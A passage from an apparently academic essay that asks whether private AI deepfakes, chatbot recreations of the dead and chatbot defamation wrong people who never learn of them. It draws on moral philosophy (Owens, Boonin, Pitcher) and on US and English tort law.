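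To serve that second interest, she needs a power that works by declaration. Owens (2026), in *Liberty, Equality, Authority*, gives the example of touch. A person who has agreed to let someone touch her can withdraw her agreement just by communicating that she is doing so, and he must then stop, even if he thinks she has no good reason. Similarly, when someone buys a house, her neighbours then need her permission to use it, though nobody had to ask them first. In the 2012 book, Owens used "authority interest" for the interest in being able to accept promises and "permissive interest" for the interest in being able to consent. Kirkpatrick calls both authority interests, which is simpler.

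The last step is that nobody can have the power to permit or refuse something unless bare wrongings, or wrongs without harm, are possible. Suppose that entering a house without permission wronged the owner only when it harmed her. Her refusal would then make no difference to whether a harmless intruder wronged her, so she would not really be deciding who could come in. If the decision is hers, anyone who ignores it wrongs her, even if he does no harm. Taylor calls such powers "machines for generating bare wrongings".

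Promises work in the same way. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a spendthrift who promises to repay a loan to a friend who never believes he will. Scanlon thinks promises bind because of the expectations they create, so he has trouble explaining why this one does. Owens thinks the spendthrift bound himself by communicating that he was taking on an obligation, even though his friend didn't trust him to meet it. The friend can still release him from the promise.

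Strictly speaking, Ripstein's intruder doesn't set back the owner's authority interest either. Her interest is in its being true that uninvited guests wrong her, and that remains true while he sleeps in her bed. He wrongs her because he goes against her decision. Living in a society that did not recognise the decision as hers would set back the interest. Kirkpatrick, however, writes of deepfakes violating the authority interest itself. This difference affects what Owens could say about case A, because Owens thinks that a normative interest gives rise to duties only where a social convention recognises them.

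### Kantian and contractualist explanations

Gardner and Shute use an argument from Kant to explain why the rape is wrong. Things are valuable because people can use them, and that makes sense only if people have a value of their own that doesn't consist in being useful. A man who treats a woman purely as something to use denies that she has this value. They reject the idea that he wrongs her by using her property without permission. If her body were property, he could say that he had found a use for it while she had none, and replying that owners get to decide would concede that a body is there to be used.

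They do give roughly that reply about clothes. In their example, an estate agent lets himself into a client's house and takes a pile of old clothes from the attic to a charity shop. The client had forgotten about the clothes, had no use for them, and never finds out. The agent still violates the client's rights, because a system of property rights helps people in general to make good use of things, and the client's right is part of that system. Owens disagrees with this division. He thinks rights over bodies and property come from the same interest, and that their differences matter in practice but are not fundamental.

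The Kantian explanation fits the rape better than it fits the other cases. The intruder uses a bed, and the anthropologist breaks his word, but neither obviously treats a person as a thing. *Rethinking the Wrong of Rape* also mentions John Stanton-Ife's objection that Gardner and Shute tolerate objectification in prostitution and pornography when the people involved consent, so objectification alone can hardly be the whole wrong. Consent has to be part of the explanation, and Owens's theory is about consent.

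Healey prefers a contractualist explanation. On Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Rahul Kumar adds that such principles tell people what they can legitimately expect of one another, and that a person wrongs someone by failing to meet those expectations. Interests matter in choosing the principles. A homeowner can reasonably reject a principle that lets anyone use her bed whenever they like, because she has interests in privacy and in running her own life. Once she is entitled to expect people to stay out, the intruder wrongs her by coming in, even if the intrusion damages none of those interests.

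A critic can propose a narrower principle that lets people make sexual images of others only when discovery is impossible. The woman in case A can't reject it out of concern for her reputation or peace of mind, because neither is at risk. A contractualist can answer that nobody could be trusted to apply it, since the person deciding whether discovery was impossible would be the one who wanted the picture. This is a strong reply to any real creator, whose laptop won't meet Öhman's conditions. But it doesn't explain what is wrong in case A, where the conditions do hold. An explanation has to give the woman a reason to object to the permission even when it doesn't harm her. The obvious candidate is an interest in deciding whether others may make such images of her, which is very close to what Owens says she has.

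### Objections to harmless wrongs

Risk probably explains part of the reaction to Ripstein's example of an intruder who naps in someone else's house, since real intruders break things and leave traces. It may also explain part of the reaction to stories of secret betrayal. But a plumber whom the owner has let in is more likely to damage the house than a sleeper in a hairnet, and the plumber doesn't wrong her merely by being there. If the difference is that she accepted the risk from the plumber, then her permission explains most of why only the intruder wrongs her.

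Another explanation is that people are reacting to the wrongdoer's character. Voyeurs are creepy, and the man who naps in strangers' beds is odd. Foot's own explanation is of this sort. She regards promising as a tool that people invented to help them live better, and a disposition to break promises as a defect in a human being. Because this explanation concerns a defect in the anthropologist and not the man he photographs, it could show, in Thompson's terms, that the anthropologist did wrong, but not that he wronged anybody.

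The man could have given permission, which counts against this explanation. If he had said, "Go ahead, take the picture," the anthropologist would have shown no defect of character by taking it, so the judgement about the anthropologist's character seems to depend on what he owed the man. People of good character can also trespass. Someone who rents a holiday cottage and by honest mistake spends a night in the identical one next door would probably feel that she owed its owner an apology, though nobody would think worse of her. The objection is stronger in the case of secret watching, where it is less clear that the watcher breaches anyone's rights, and where disgust at him could easily be mistaken for a judgement that he wronged the people he watched.

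A utilitarian might also question the point of a right that protects nobody's welfare. Most defenders answer that the right does protect welfare, though not on every occasion. Taylor develops this answer without using Owens's normative interests. People can follow a shared practice only if they can see whether others are following it and if it covers situations that come up regularly, so its rules have to be fairly coarse. Following them will therefore do nobody any good in some unusual situations. Owens describes a father who has lost interest in his adult children and fails to keep in touch with them, and Taylor adds that the children don't care either. The father still has a duty to keep in touch, because people generally understand parenthood to include that duty.

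A familiar weakness of this answer is that if a rule's value lies in the practice as a whole, it is hard to see why a breach that nobody will ever notice should matter. Such a breach cannot encourage others to break the rule or weaken their trust. Owens has a simpler answer, that having the say over some things matters to people for its own sake. A right that lapsed whenever its holder would not find out would not give her that say.

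But then Owens has to show that people have this interest, and Healey thinks he has only assumed it. Healey imagines a woman, Sally, who claims that a man wrongs someone on another continent by singing a nursery rhyme, because that person has an interest in his not singing it. Her reason explains nothing unless she can show how the singing makes that person's life go worse. Healey thinks Owens is in the same position when he explains the wrong of a harmless trespass by an interest in its being a wrong. Without independent evidence that people have that interest, citing it doesn't explain the wrong.

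The best reply is that the interest explains much more than trespass. According to Taylor, it also helps explain why a promise must be accepted before it binds, why its recipient can cancel it, and why promises obtained by deception or duress are invalid. Sally's nursery rhyme explains nothing else. But Taylor thinks social practices could account for some of what Owens explains, so Owens's evidence is weaker than it first looks.

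Healey also objects that the theory counts too many wrongs. It implies that a surgeon who operates without consent wrongs the patient twice, by ignoring his authority and by damaging his other interests. Healey adds that, on Owens's view, a patient who consented to an operation without choosing it could complain that the surgeon had wronged him. This seems mistaken if his consent was free and informed.

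### Whether a likeness is like a home

Nearly everyone recognises rights concerning bodies, homes and promises, so the debate is mostly over how to explain them. Applying the argument to AI output requires a further claim, that people have a comparable right over their likeness or over what others say about them. Pruss (2012), in *Voyeurism and lustful fantasies*, describes three ways a man could see or picture strangers naked for sexual purposes and without their consent. He could wear goggles that let him see through their clothes. He could wear computerised goggles that work out what they very probably look like underneath, using their visible features, the way their clothes hang and a large database of bodies. Or he could just imagine it. Pruss regards the first as clear voyeurism and asks whether the second is really much different. Someone who thinks that imagining is harmless and wrongs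 nobody can likewise ask whether the second is really much different from the third.

Owens's theory gives some support to a right over one's likeness. He traces rights over bodies and property to an interest in identifying with things, which leads to an interest in controlling them. People certainly identify with their faces. But the picture in case A is a file that the man made on his computer, and the woman has never seen it. Owens would also have to say which uses of her face she controls. Kirkpatrick gives the example of a customer who shows a hairdresser a stranger's photograph to explain what haircut he wants. The customer uses the stranger's image without permission but seems to wrong nobody. Kirkpatrick therefore defends a narrower right against "algorithmic conscription", the use of a person's face or voice as raw material for generating new performances. He admits that he has reached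 an "intuition stalemate" with readers who don't already think that a private deepfake is wrong. American law gives people some control over commercial uses of their names and likenesses, but case A isn't commercial.

A right to control what others say about oneself is harder to defend. If the man in case B had that right, a journalist would need his permission to report a crime he had committed. He may have a narrower right against false accusations, but then the wrong comes mainly from the falsehood and the danger to his reputation rather than from the lack of his permission. The right is even harder to defend in case C, because people constantly make guesses about one another, and philosophers disagree about whether merely believing something about a person can wrong her.

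Owens's theory also has difficulty with new technology. If duties of this kind depend on social conventions, and a society has no settled convention about private AI images, the woman in case A has an interest in there being a rule, but the man hasn't broken one. Healey objects that the basic wrong of rape cannot depend on convention, and he is surely right. Depending on convention is less absurd for generated images, but it would mean that whether the man wrongs her could vary with where and when he makes the picture.

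## Whether AI recreations can harm or wrong the dead

A living person could in principle find out about almost anything an AI system generates about them, but someone it recreates after their death never will, assuming that there is no afterlife. Posthumous harm is harm to a person from something that happens after their death, and people have connected it with unfelt harm since antiquity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (July 2026 revision) quotes Aristotle's report of a popular belief that a dead man can have good and bad fortune, just as a living man can have them without noticing.

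The actor Val Kilmer died in 2025. The makers of the historical film *As Deep as the Grave* had cast him years earlier as a Catholic priest, but he was too ill to film anything, so they used generative AI to produce his performance. They say that his estate approved the project, accepted payment and supplied material, according to ABC News' *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026). Kilmer appears in almost an hour of the three-hour film, and the recreation draws on archive images, voice recordings and family material (Sempere, *As deep as the grave*, 2026). The production company expects to release the film in 2027.

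Jennifer Crecente was an 18-year-old high school senior in Austin, Texas, when her ex-boyfriend murdered her in 2006. In October 2024 an automatic alert led her father, Drew, to a chatbot with her name and yearbook photograph on Character.AI, a website where users create chatbots and talk to them. By then the chatbot had been used in at least 69 chats, according to Loh's *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot*. Its profile called her a video game journalist. According to The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024), Drew suggested that an AI-written biography might have confused her with his brother Brian, who founded a video game news site. The company deleted the chatbot the same day, after Brian complained publicly.

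### The missing subject

In Boonin's example, Bob is alive when Carol cheats on him, but Jennifer Crecente had been dead for about 18 years when a user made a chatbot of her, so it is hard to see whom the chatbot could have harmed. Philosophers call this the problem of the subject. Franchitti's *I Owe It to Her* quotes a blunt version from the philosopher George Pitcher, who wrote that the dead, if they exist at all, "are so much dust". Someone can therefore reject the experience requirement and still deny that posthumous harm is possible.

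The argument depends on what Heathwood calls the Existence Requirement, the principle that an event is bad in itself for someone at a given time only if she exists at that time. Under this principle, an act can still harm someone who doesn't exist yet. If a company dumps toxic waste near a house where a boy will be born two years later, it can harm him, because he exists by the time he falls ill. An act after someone's death can't harm her in this way, because she no longer exists when its effects occur. So anyone who believes in posthumous harm has to say when the dead person is worse off, which is the problem of timing.

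| When the dead person is worse off | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| While she was alive | A later event seems to change the past |
| After her death | Nobody exists then to be worse off |
| At no particular time | Other harms, such as headaches, happen at particular times |

Few philosophers choose the second answer. The Stanford entry compares a corpse with a bag of concrete, which has no level of well-being, not even zero. Some writers have looked for something else that could be harmed, and Christopher Frugé once proposed that people continue after death as abstract objects. Heathwood doubts that such an object could be well or badly off, since it isn't conscious.

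The third answer works better for death itself than for insults after death, where it looks contrived. Dying at 18 can make a whole life much worse than it would otherwise have been, and we can make that comparison without saying when the harm occurs. But if mocking a living woman behind her back harms her when the mockery happens, it is odd to say that mocking a dead woman harms her at no time.

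### Pitcher's answer and Boonin's third premise

Pitcher gave the most influential defence of the first answer in 1984, which *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* (Hauskeller, 2017) explains and then criticises. Pitcher separates the post-mortem person, who is dust, from the ante-mortem person, who lived. If a man promises his friend to do something after her death and then doesn't do it, he breaks his promise to the friend who lived. Pitcher says the person who lived can also be harmed, and defines harm as something contrary to a person's more important desires and interests.

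Pitcher's main example is the philosopher George Berkeley, whose son William died at 14. Pitcher supposes that an inherited condition had made an early death inevitable. In that case, having a son who would die young was a misfortune for Berkeley whether or not he knew it, and Pitcher thinks it would still have been one if Berkeley had died first.

Suppose an actress wants, from the age of 30 until her death at 80, that nobody ever recreate her, and a studio does so ten years after she dies. On Pitcher's account, her life went worse during the 50 years she had that wish. Pitcher argues that the studio makes this true about the past without changing the past. Similarly, if the world had ended under the president after Ronald Reagan, Reagan would have been the second-to-last president while he was still in office, even though the end of the world would have caused nothing during his term.

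Boonin also dates the harm to when the person was alive and had the desire, though he rejects Pitcher's version of the account. The third premise of his argument is that if frustrating someone's desire harms her, then an act can harm her even after her death. Timmerman explains that the positive case for this premise is short. People have desires about what happens after they die, so events after their deaths can frustrate those desires. Boonin compares desires with beliefs. If the actress believed that nobody would ever recreate her, the studio's film means that her belief was false all along, and nobody finds that mysterious.

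The comparison with false beliefs explains how a later event can frustrate an earlier desire, but a false belief doesn't by itself make anyone's life worse. Boonin's second premise concerns whether a frustrated desire does. Chan points out that anyone who prefers an objective list of what makes a life go well can use it in place of desires in the third premise and reach the same conclusion.

In *Retroactive Harms and Wrongs* (2012), Steven Luper defends a similar position by rebutting the argument for the opposite one. He states that argument in seven steps, which are roughly as follows.

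1. If an event after someone's death harms her, she suffers the harm at some time.
2. If she suffers it while she is alive, a later event causes an earlier one.
3. Later events never cause earlier ones.
4. If she suffers it at any other time, she suffers it when she does not exist.
5. Nothing suffers harm when it does not exist.
6. So no event after someone's death harms her.

Luper accepts step 3 and rejects steps 1 and 2. He thinks that dying may be bad for a person without being bad for them at any particular time, and that some events after people die are bad for them while they are alive, without backward causation.

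Hauskeller objects that this works only if the future is already settled. If the studio might still drop its plans, it isn't yet true that anyone will recreate the actress, so nothing about the recreation can be harming her now. Heathwood answers that someone who thinks the future is open can say that her desire becomes frustrated only when the film is made. That may be a strange thing to say about a desire she no longer has, but it isn't backward causation. Timmerman reports that Boonin's argument is meant to succeed on any combination of views about time and truth.

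Hauskeller's other objection is that a life would never be complete. He imagines that his great book is destroyed after his death, someone finds a copy 200 years later, and people forget it again after a thousand years. His life would seem to turn bad, then good, then bad. Pitcher can reply that the life's goodness never changed, only other people's estimates of it. But he has to accept that a chatbot built in the year 3000 could bear on how well a person is doing today.

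### Desires that end with the person

The dead no longer have any desires, including those that AI recreations are said to frustrate. Asker's example of a man whose taste in music changes suggests that old desires often stop mattering. The philosopher Ernest Partridge argued that an event can harm someone by thwarting a desire only if she still has it when the event happens, which rules out posthumous harm.

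The usual reply is that some desires do not depend on their own survival. Someone who wants to go for a walk tomorrow usually wants it only if she still feels like it then, but nobody wants to be cremated only on condition that she will still want it when she is dead. Such desires surely exist, but they can still seem not to count. In Heathwood's version of the birthday case, a six-year-old wants to ride a roller coaster at fifty whether or not he still feels like it then. Heathwood thinks that skipping the ride isn't bad for him, even if he lost the wish by hitting his head. This judgment counts against Asker's suggestion that desires people lose involuntarily can still matter.

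A defender can say that skipping the ride does harm him a little, but that the harm is in the past, and people reasonably care less about past harms. Posthumous harm would then be real but matter little to what anyone should do now, so a studio could admit that it had made an actor's life worse and carry on. Heathwood doubts that this follows, because it is less clearly reasonable to discount past harms that happened to someone else or were not felt.

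### What Kilmer wanted

In *Does AI-Resurrection Harm the Dead?*, Burkett (2026) applies these theories to Kilmer. A hedonist will say that the film cannot harm him. For a desire theorist, the answer depends on what he wanted, and Burkett finds that he wanted to be in it. He had accepted the role, the director says he thought the story was important and wanted his name on it, and his daughter says he was optimistic about new technology. Burkett also reports that Kilmer had helped create an AI voice for his part in *Top Gun: Maverick*.

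Most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the film. Kilmer's acceptance of the role is independent evidence, but it shows that he wanted to play the priest, and a generated performance may not count as playing him. The film fulfils his wish if he wanted the story told with his face in it, but not if he wanted to act again. Helping to build a voice for his own use is also different from agreeing to an hour on screen that he would never see.

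Suppose he did want it. If people can be harmed after death, they can presumably be benefited too, so Pitcher's account implies that the film made Kilmer's life better while he was ill and unable to work. Scarre (2013), in *The vulnerability of the dead*, makes this hard to believe with the example of Vin Gough, a painter who longs for the critics' approval, dies poor and miserable without it, and then becomes famous. Scarre finds it strained to say that the fame raised Gough's well-being during those miserable years.

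Yet Scarre thinks that King Priam would be a tragic figure even if he had died while the Greek fleet was still on its way to destroy Troy. He explains the difference by saying that well-being has felt and unfelt parts, and that the painter's story draws attention to his misery, while Priam's draws attention to the ruin of his life's work. If Vin Gough had been a confident man painting for posterity, his later fame would seem good for him. On Scarre's approach, the film might be good for Kilmer if the story really was one of his projects, though it did not make his last years feel any better.

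Jennifer Crecente can't have had a wish about such chatbots, because she died long before anyone could make one. She may well have wanted strangers not to use her photograph or invent a career for her, but that is a guess. An argument that the chatbot harmed her whatever she wanted would need an objective list of things that are bad for people regardless of their desires, perhaps including degradation. Barbara Baum Levenbook argues that sexual abuse of a corpse degrades the person whose corpse it is, and turning a murder victim into a chatbot for amusement could be a much milder case of the same thing. But an objective account gives no good date for the harm. Pitcher can date it to the years when the person had the relevant desire, but Crecente may not have had one.

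### The Epicurean denial

Epicurus held that everything good or bad for us lies in sensation, and that death is the end of sensation. The philosopher James Stacey Taylor defends a modern version of this view in his 2012 book *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics*. According to a review of the book, he claims that death doesn't harm the person who dies, that posthumous harm is impossible, and that nobody can wrong the dead.

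James Stacey Taylor argues against Pitcher with an example from Dorothy Grover, in which someone proves after a man's death that he was a murderer. People can then correctly call the living man a murderer, but the proof did not make his life go worse. Taylor thinks being worse off is a causal matter, so a later event can't bring it about. Heathwood thinks a desire theorist can resist this. If having a frustrated desire is itself a way of being worse off, then once everyone grants that a later event can frustrate the desire, no further causation is needed. This disagreement is again about desire theories of well-being, and cases involving the dead add less to it than one might expect.

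Luper argues in *Posthumous Harm* (2004) that denying posthumous harm has unwelcome results. It would make it irrational to care about one's reputation after death, and it would give other people a strong initial case for ignoring one's instructions about property. James Stacey Taylor can answer the first point by distinguishing harm to a person, which affects her experience, from harm for a person, which thwarts her interests without changing her well-being. An actor who spent his career refusing advertisements could reasonably mind if a company made one with his face after his death, because people care about many things apart from their own well-being. One reviewer suspects that the distinction makes no real difference, but it does at least explain why a parent can care what happens to her children after her death without thinking that it will affect how well she lived.

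His view of death is harder to accept because it implies that Jennifer Crecente's murderer did not harm her by taking away the rest of her life, although any fear or pain she felt would count as harm. Someone can reject posthumous harm without accepting this view of death. A hedonist can say that the murder was a terrible harm because it deprived her of decades of good experiences, and that the chatbot did not harm her because it did not change the good or bad experiences in her life.

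### Wronging without harming the dead

Hauskeller thinks that people can wrong the dead but can't harm them. He compares wronging to remembering, which a person can do to someone who no longer exists, and harming to kicking, which requires the other person to be there. Partridge also thought that the dead can be wronged but not harmed. Wronging without harm looks like an easy solution to the problem of timing.

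It may not be so easy. Heathwood notes that if a person must exist to suffer harm, someone could equally say that she must exist for her rights to be violated. James Stacey Taylor does say that the dead have no rights. Walter Ott, in Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead*, argues that we have duties to one another only where we can harm or benefit one another, and he thinks that an act after a woman's death could harm her before it only through time travel. The example of the nap in the stranger's bed was designed to refute Ott's premise about duties. Anyone who thinks that the intruder wrongs the homeowner without harming her needs some other reason to deny duties to the dead.

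On Pitcher's distinction, a promise to a dying woman creates a duty to her while she is alive to accept it, and only the keeping of it comes later. The makers of *As Deep as the Grave* had dealt with Kilmer in person, so they could have owed him such a duty, for instance if they had agreed never to use a double. The person who made the chatbot had, as far as anyone knows, no dealings with Jennifer Crecente. That user wronged her only if people have a general right over their names and faces, which is doubtful even for the living, and that right still binds others after its holder dies.

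On Owens's account, such a right lets its holder decide what is allowed. The dead woman can't decide anything now, and the chatbot isn't known to have gone against any decision she made. That alone doesn't excuse the user, since someone entering a house needs the owner's permission even if she never told him to stay out. But when a homeowner dies, visitors need permission from whoever owns the house next. It is much less obvious that control over a face can pass to somebody else in this way.

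### Deadbots and the bereaved

A chatbot that imitates a dead person is often called a deadbot. Much of the objection to unwanted deadbots concerns their effects on the living. Drew Crecente said that his pulse was racing when he found his daughter's profile, and that he wanted a button to make it stop. In a letter to the company, reported by Daily Dot (2024), he complained of harm to her friends and family. Any theory of well-being can count his experience as harm, because he plainly suffered.

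The father suffered only because he found out about the chatbot. He had set up an alert for his daughter's name as part of his work against teenage dating violence, and a father without one might never have seen the page. Character.AI's terms already banned impersonation, yet the chatbot stayed up until the family complained. Bereaved relatives can therefore be in the same position as a living person who never learns what an AI generated about them. The argument over unfelt harm applies to them without the problem of whether there is still anyone to harm. If parents have an interest in what strangers do with a dead child's face, the 69 chats may have harmed that interest before the alert arrived.

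A complaint on behalf of the dead can also conflict with the family's feelings. Suppose a man writes that he wants nobody to imitate him after his death, and his widow builds a private chatbot from his messages and finds it a comfort. She is better off and nobody else is affected, so if anyone has a complaint, it is her husband. According to Chan, Boonin suggests weighing such competing reasons by the strength of the desires behind them. Chan finds this inadequate for hard cases. Her example is the cemeteries of Paris, which were overflowing in the late 1700s. The dead would presumably not have wanted the city to dig them up and display them in the Catacombs, but the living clearly benefited. Weighing at least seems possible in the widow's case, and her need could reasonably outweigh his wish if the need was great and the wish was mild.

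Accuracy is a more pressing question for interactive Holocaust testimony. For a project of the USC Shoah Foundation, survivors filmed answers to long lists of questions, and software plays whichever recorded answer best fits what a museum visitor asks. The software may choose badly, but the survivor did say the words. A generative system trained on the same interviews could make a survivor appear to say things they never said, including accounts of events that never happened. That would go against the aim of someone who testified so that people would know the truth, and it is about as strong a case for posthumous harm as a desire theory can offer. Visitors who came away with false history would have a separate complaint, even if the survivor's family had approved every line.

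### Reputation and likeness after death

Claims for defamation usually end when the person concerned dies. Feinberg, whom Heathwood quotes, suggested in 1974 that the law apparently followed the maxim that what a dead man doesn't know can't hurt him. According to Williams's *Gossip and Gore* (2018), the legal scholar Don Herzog disputes the maxim in his 2017 book *Defaming the Dead*, arguing that events after people's deaths can harm them. If Herzog is right, the maxim is a poor reason for ending the claim, though there may be better ones, such as the difficulty of trying a case about someone who can't give evidence.

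The law in England and Wales also protects the privacy of the dead too little, according to Nwabueze and White in *Privacy law and the dead*. They use Boonin's argument to justify a right to privacy after death, so their case is only as strong as his, and most hedonists will reject his first premise.

In some places, rights in a person's likeness continue after death. California has long protected the names, voices and likenesses of celebrities for 70 years after their deaths, and a law it passed in 2024 generally requires consent from whoever holds the rights to use digital replicas of them in films and sound recordings. The protection covers people whose likeness had commercial value when they died or gained it because of their death. A famous actor like Kilmer easily qualifies, but a murdered high-school student may not, although her family had far more to object to than his did.

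Such rights also pass to heirs, who can sell permission. This works in Kilmer's case because his estate's consent agrees with the evidence of his own wishes. But an heir can consent to something the dead person would have hated, and that consent is usually legally sufficient unless the dead person left binding instructions. A law based on Boonin's argument would have to start from what the dead person wanted, and the heirs' permission would matter mainly as evidence of that.

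## Which civil wrongs require the victim to know

Judges have long dealt with victims who were unaware of the wrong, such as a sleeping stranger who is kissed or an absent neighbour who is slandered. A civil wrong is called a tort, and someone who proves one can usually recover money from the wrongdoer. The dignitary torts protect a person's dignity or personality, so a victim can sometimes win without physical injury or financial loss. In the United States, state judges developed most of these rules. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors, summarises them in volumes called Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to.

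Tort law is imperfect evidence about morality, because courts reject some legitimate complaints as too small or too hard to prove, and nearly everyone who sues has already learned what happened. But torts differ a lot in whether the victim had to know at the time and whether anyone else had to see anything.

### Touching, threatening and confining

An offensive battery is an intentional touching, without consent, that offends a reasonable sense of personal dignity. The victim doesn't have to know about it. *Restatement of the Law of Torts Annotated with Kentucky Decisions* (Russell, 1933) printed an early version of the American Law Institute's rules, under which a surgeon who examines an anaesthetised woman without her consent is liable to her, as is someone who kisses a sleeping person without waking her. A surgeon who removes a polyp while operating on a patient's nose is also liable if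 the patient had refused to let him remove it, even though the removal is painless and successful.

The American Law Institute's *Battery*, a 2015 draft for the third Restatement, defines offensive contact by what a reasonable person would find offensive, and concludes that the victim need not have felt offended. It found no case that failed because the plaintiff was too thick-skinned. A few states, including California, have jury instructions that seem to also require the victim to have been offended. The draft adds that someone who wasn't offended would be unlikely to sue, and that a jury would be unlikely to award her much.

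One note in the draft fits badly with this, because it makes the toucher's motives relevant to offence only if the victim becomes aware of them. Suppose a doctor examines an anaesthetised patient for sexual reasons, but makes only the movements a proper examination would involve. If his motive doesn't count until she learns of it, he might not have committed a battery yet. Elsewhere, though, the draft treats any nonconsensual touching with a sexual purpose as offensive, and cites a Vermont case where the judge reasoned that a patient's consent to medical care does not cover sexual touching. That seems the better answer, and it makes the wrong depend on what she agreed to, whether or not she ever finds out.

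In tort law, assault means making someone expect an immediate harmful or offensive touching, so a victim who doesn't know of the threat at the time has no claim. In an example that Russell printed, a man points a pistol at someone's back, and a bystander overpowers him before he can shoot. The intended victim realises what nearly happened only when he turns round afterwards. The gunman is not liable to him for assault, although he is guilty of a serious crime.

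In *Reynolds v. MacFarlane*, a Utah case in CALI's *Revisiting Assault and Battery*, a single act was a battery but not an assault. A man came up quietly behind a co-worker and snatched a ten-dollar bill out of his hand. The trial court rejected the assault claim because the co-worker hadn't noticed him until afterwards. The appeal court found a battery because the law treats something a person is holding as part of the person.

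For false imprisonment, the *Restatement 2d on Torts* requires that the victim either be conscious of the confinement or be harmed by it. Casebriefs' *Parvi v. City of Kingston* describes a New York case in which police picked up a drunk man, drove him out of the city and left him on a golf course. He wandered onto a motorway and a car hit him. He could remember little or nothing of the evening, but the rule required him to have been conscious of the confinement at the time, not to remember it later. New York courts still require consciousness of the confinement, according to the New York Appellate Digest.

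In English law, by contrast, someone can be falsely imprisoned without knowing it, as the House of Lords accepted in *Murray v Ministry of Defence* (1988). Lord Griffiths thought personal liberty important enough for a claim to succeed without proof of damage, though he expected someone unaware of the confinement to recover only nominal damages, a token sum that marks the breach of a right. Such a claim is close to a legal version of bare wronging.

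No single theory explains these rules. In *Restating the Intentional Torts to Persons*, Simons and Cardi (2018), who led the drafting of this part of the third Restatement, take the view that the torts protect different interests and owe much of their shape to history. The tort of assault protects people from a kind of fear, so it makes sense that someone who felt no fear has no claim. The tort of battery protects a person's control over who touches her. Confinement can be bad because a person feels trapped or because she can't leave, which may be why English and American judges disagree about whether she must know she is confined.

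Tort law also distinguishes between kinds of property. Ripstein's intruder would be liable for entering the house even though he did no damage, but probably not for borrowing a movable object such as the bed. Under the Restatement, someone who meddles with another person's belongings is liable only if he takes them, damages them, keeps the owner from using them for a substantial time or does some other harm. So American law recognises harmless wrongs to bodies and land much more readily than to belongings. A picture of someone's face doesn't clearly belong to any of these categories.

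### Hidden cameras and public exposure

William Prosser, a scholar who later helped write the Restatement (Second) of Torts, argued in 1960 that American courts had created four privacy torts under one name. The one most relevant to secret acts is intrusion, which means intentionally prying into someone's private space or affairs in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. It doesn't require the intruder to show or tell anyone what he found.

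In *Hamberger v. Eastman* (1964), a married couple in New Hampshire discovered that their landlord had hidden a listening device in their bedroom. He objected that they hadn't alleged anyone had listened. The state's supreme court let the claim go ahead and said that whether anyone had listened would affect only the amount of damages. The Iowa Supreme Court went a little further in *Koeppel v. Speirs* (2011). An employer had hidden a camera in an office bathroom and said it had never worked there. The court held that an employee only had to prove that the equipment could have invaded her privacy.

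Cases about hidden cameras and listening devices come close to a wrong that nobody experiences, because the victims knew nothing while the device was in place and perhaps nobody watched or listened. But the judges may only have been guarding against watching that they couldn't detect. The person who hid the camera usually controls the evidence of what it recorded, so requiring proof of viewing would let many voyeurs escape liability. The plaintiffs had also found the devices and were upset, which gave the courts an ordinary felt harm to compensate.

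Hidden cameras are not always unlawful. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), the director of a California home for abused children hid a camera in an office to find out who was viewing pornography on a computer there at night. The two women who worked in the office by day found the camera, which had never recorded them. The state's supreme court agreed that there had been an intrusion, but ruled that it wasn't offensive enough to make the home liable, because the director had a good reason for the camera and had limited the filming.

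Two of Prosser's other torts require publicity, but the victim doesn't need to know about it. Public disclosure of private facts covers true information that would be highly offensive to reveal and that the public has no legitimate interest in. False light covers publicity that gives a highly offensive false impression of someone. Under the Restatement, the person responsible must also have known that the impression was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Some states, including Texas and Florida, don't recognise false light. For both torts, the information must reach the public, or enough people that it is practically certain to become public knowledge, so telling one person is not normally enough.

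### Private use as a benefit

The fourth privacy tort is appropriation, in which someone takes another person's name or likeness for what the Restatement calls "his own use or benefit". Typically, an advertiser uses a stranger's photograph to sell something. If private pleasure counts as a benefit, this tort could cover the man in case A, even though nobody else sees the picture.

There is some support for treating the satisfaction of a sexual wish as a benefit under the tort of appropriation. The Restatement's commentary extends the tort to uses that are not commercial and benefits that are not financial, though some states have statutes that cover only commercial uses. In *Felsher v. University of Evansville* (2001), a former professor had set up websites and email accounts in the names of university officials to discredit them. The Indiana Supreme Court held that he had used their names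 for his own benefit because doing so helped him pursue a personal vendetta. By the same reasoning, satisfying a sexual wish would seem to be a benefit too.

The commentary also requires that the defendant take advantage of some value in the name or likeness, such as the person's reputation, prestige or social standing. A defender of the man in case A can say that he took advantage of no such value, since he did not pass himself off as the woman or use her face to gain anyone's attention. She can answer that he wanted a picture of her in particular, so her identity was what he valued. I think her argument is stronger if "value" has its everyday meaning.

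But the well-known appropriation cases involve somebody else seeing the name or picture, as the recipients of the professor's emails did. Without that limit, the tort could cover a teenager who draws a classmate in a notebook or a widower who keeps a photograph of an old friend by his bed, since both get a private benefit from a likeness without asking. A court could exclude them by requiring the use to be highly offensive, as the other three privacy torts do, but the Restatement's definition of appropriation doesn't include that requirement. The tort's words arguably cover case A, but a court would have to extend the tort beyond the kind of case it usually covers.

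### Defamation by chatbot

Defamation is a false statement that tends to damage someone's reputation, made to at least one person other than the target, by someone who was at least negligent about whether it was true. A lie can therefore be defamation even if its target never hears of it, but an insulting letter that only she reads is not. According to the Restatement's commentary, the statement only has to tend to lower people's opinion of her, whether or not it actually does. In some cases she must also prove a financial loss.

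According to Eric Goldman's blog, the Georgia court gave three reasons for ruling against Walters. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him that it made mistakes, he knew this from experience, and the lawsuit he asked about was more recent than the model's information. Second, Walters had not shown fault. He argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to invent things, and the court answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. The court also treated Walters as a public figure on this subject, so he had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Third, he had no damages to recover.

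None of these reasons depends on whether Walters knew about the output. His claim would have been just as weak if he had never learned of it. If Riehl had been an ordinary reader who believed the output, the claim would have been stronger whether or not Walters knew. Goldman harshly criticized the lawsuit, but noted that the ruling could have broad effects. If warnings about mistakes are enough to defeat a claim, he wrote, plaintiffs in such lawsuits would have little left to argue.

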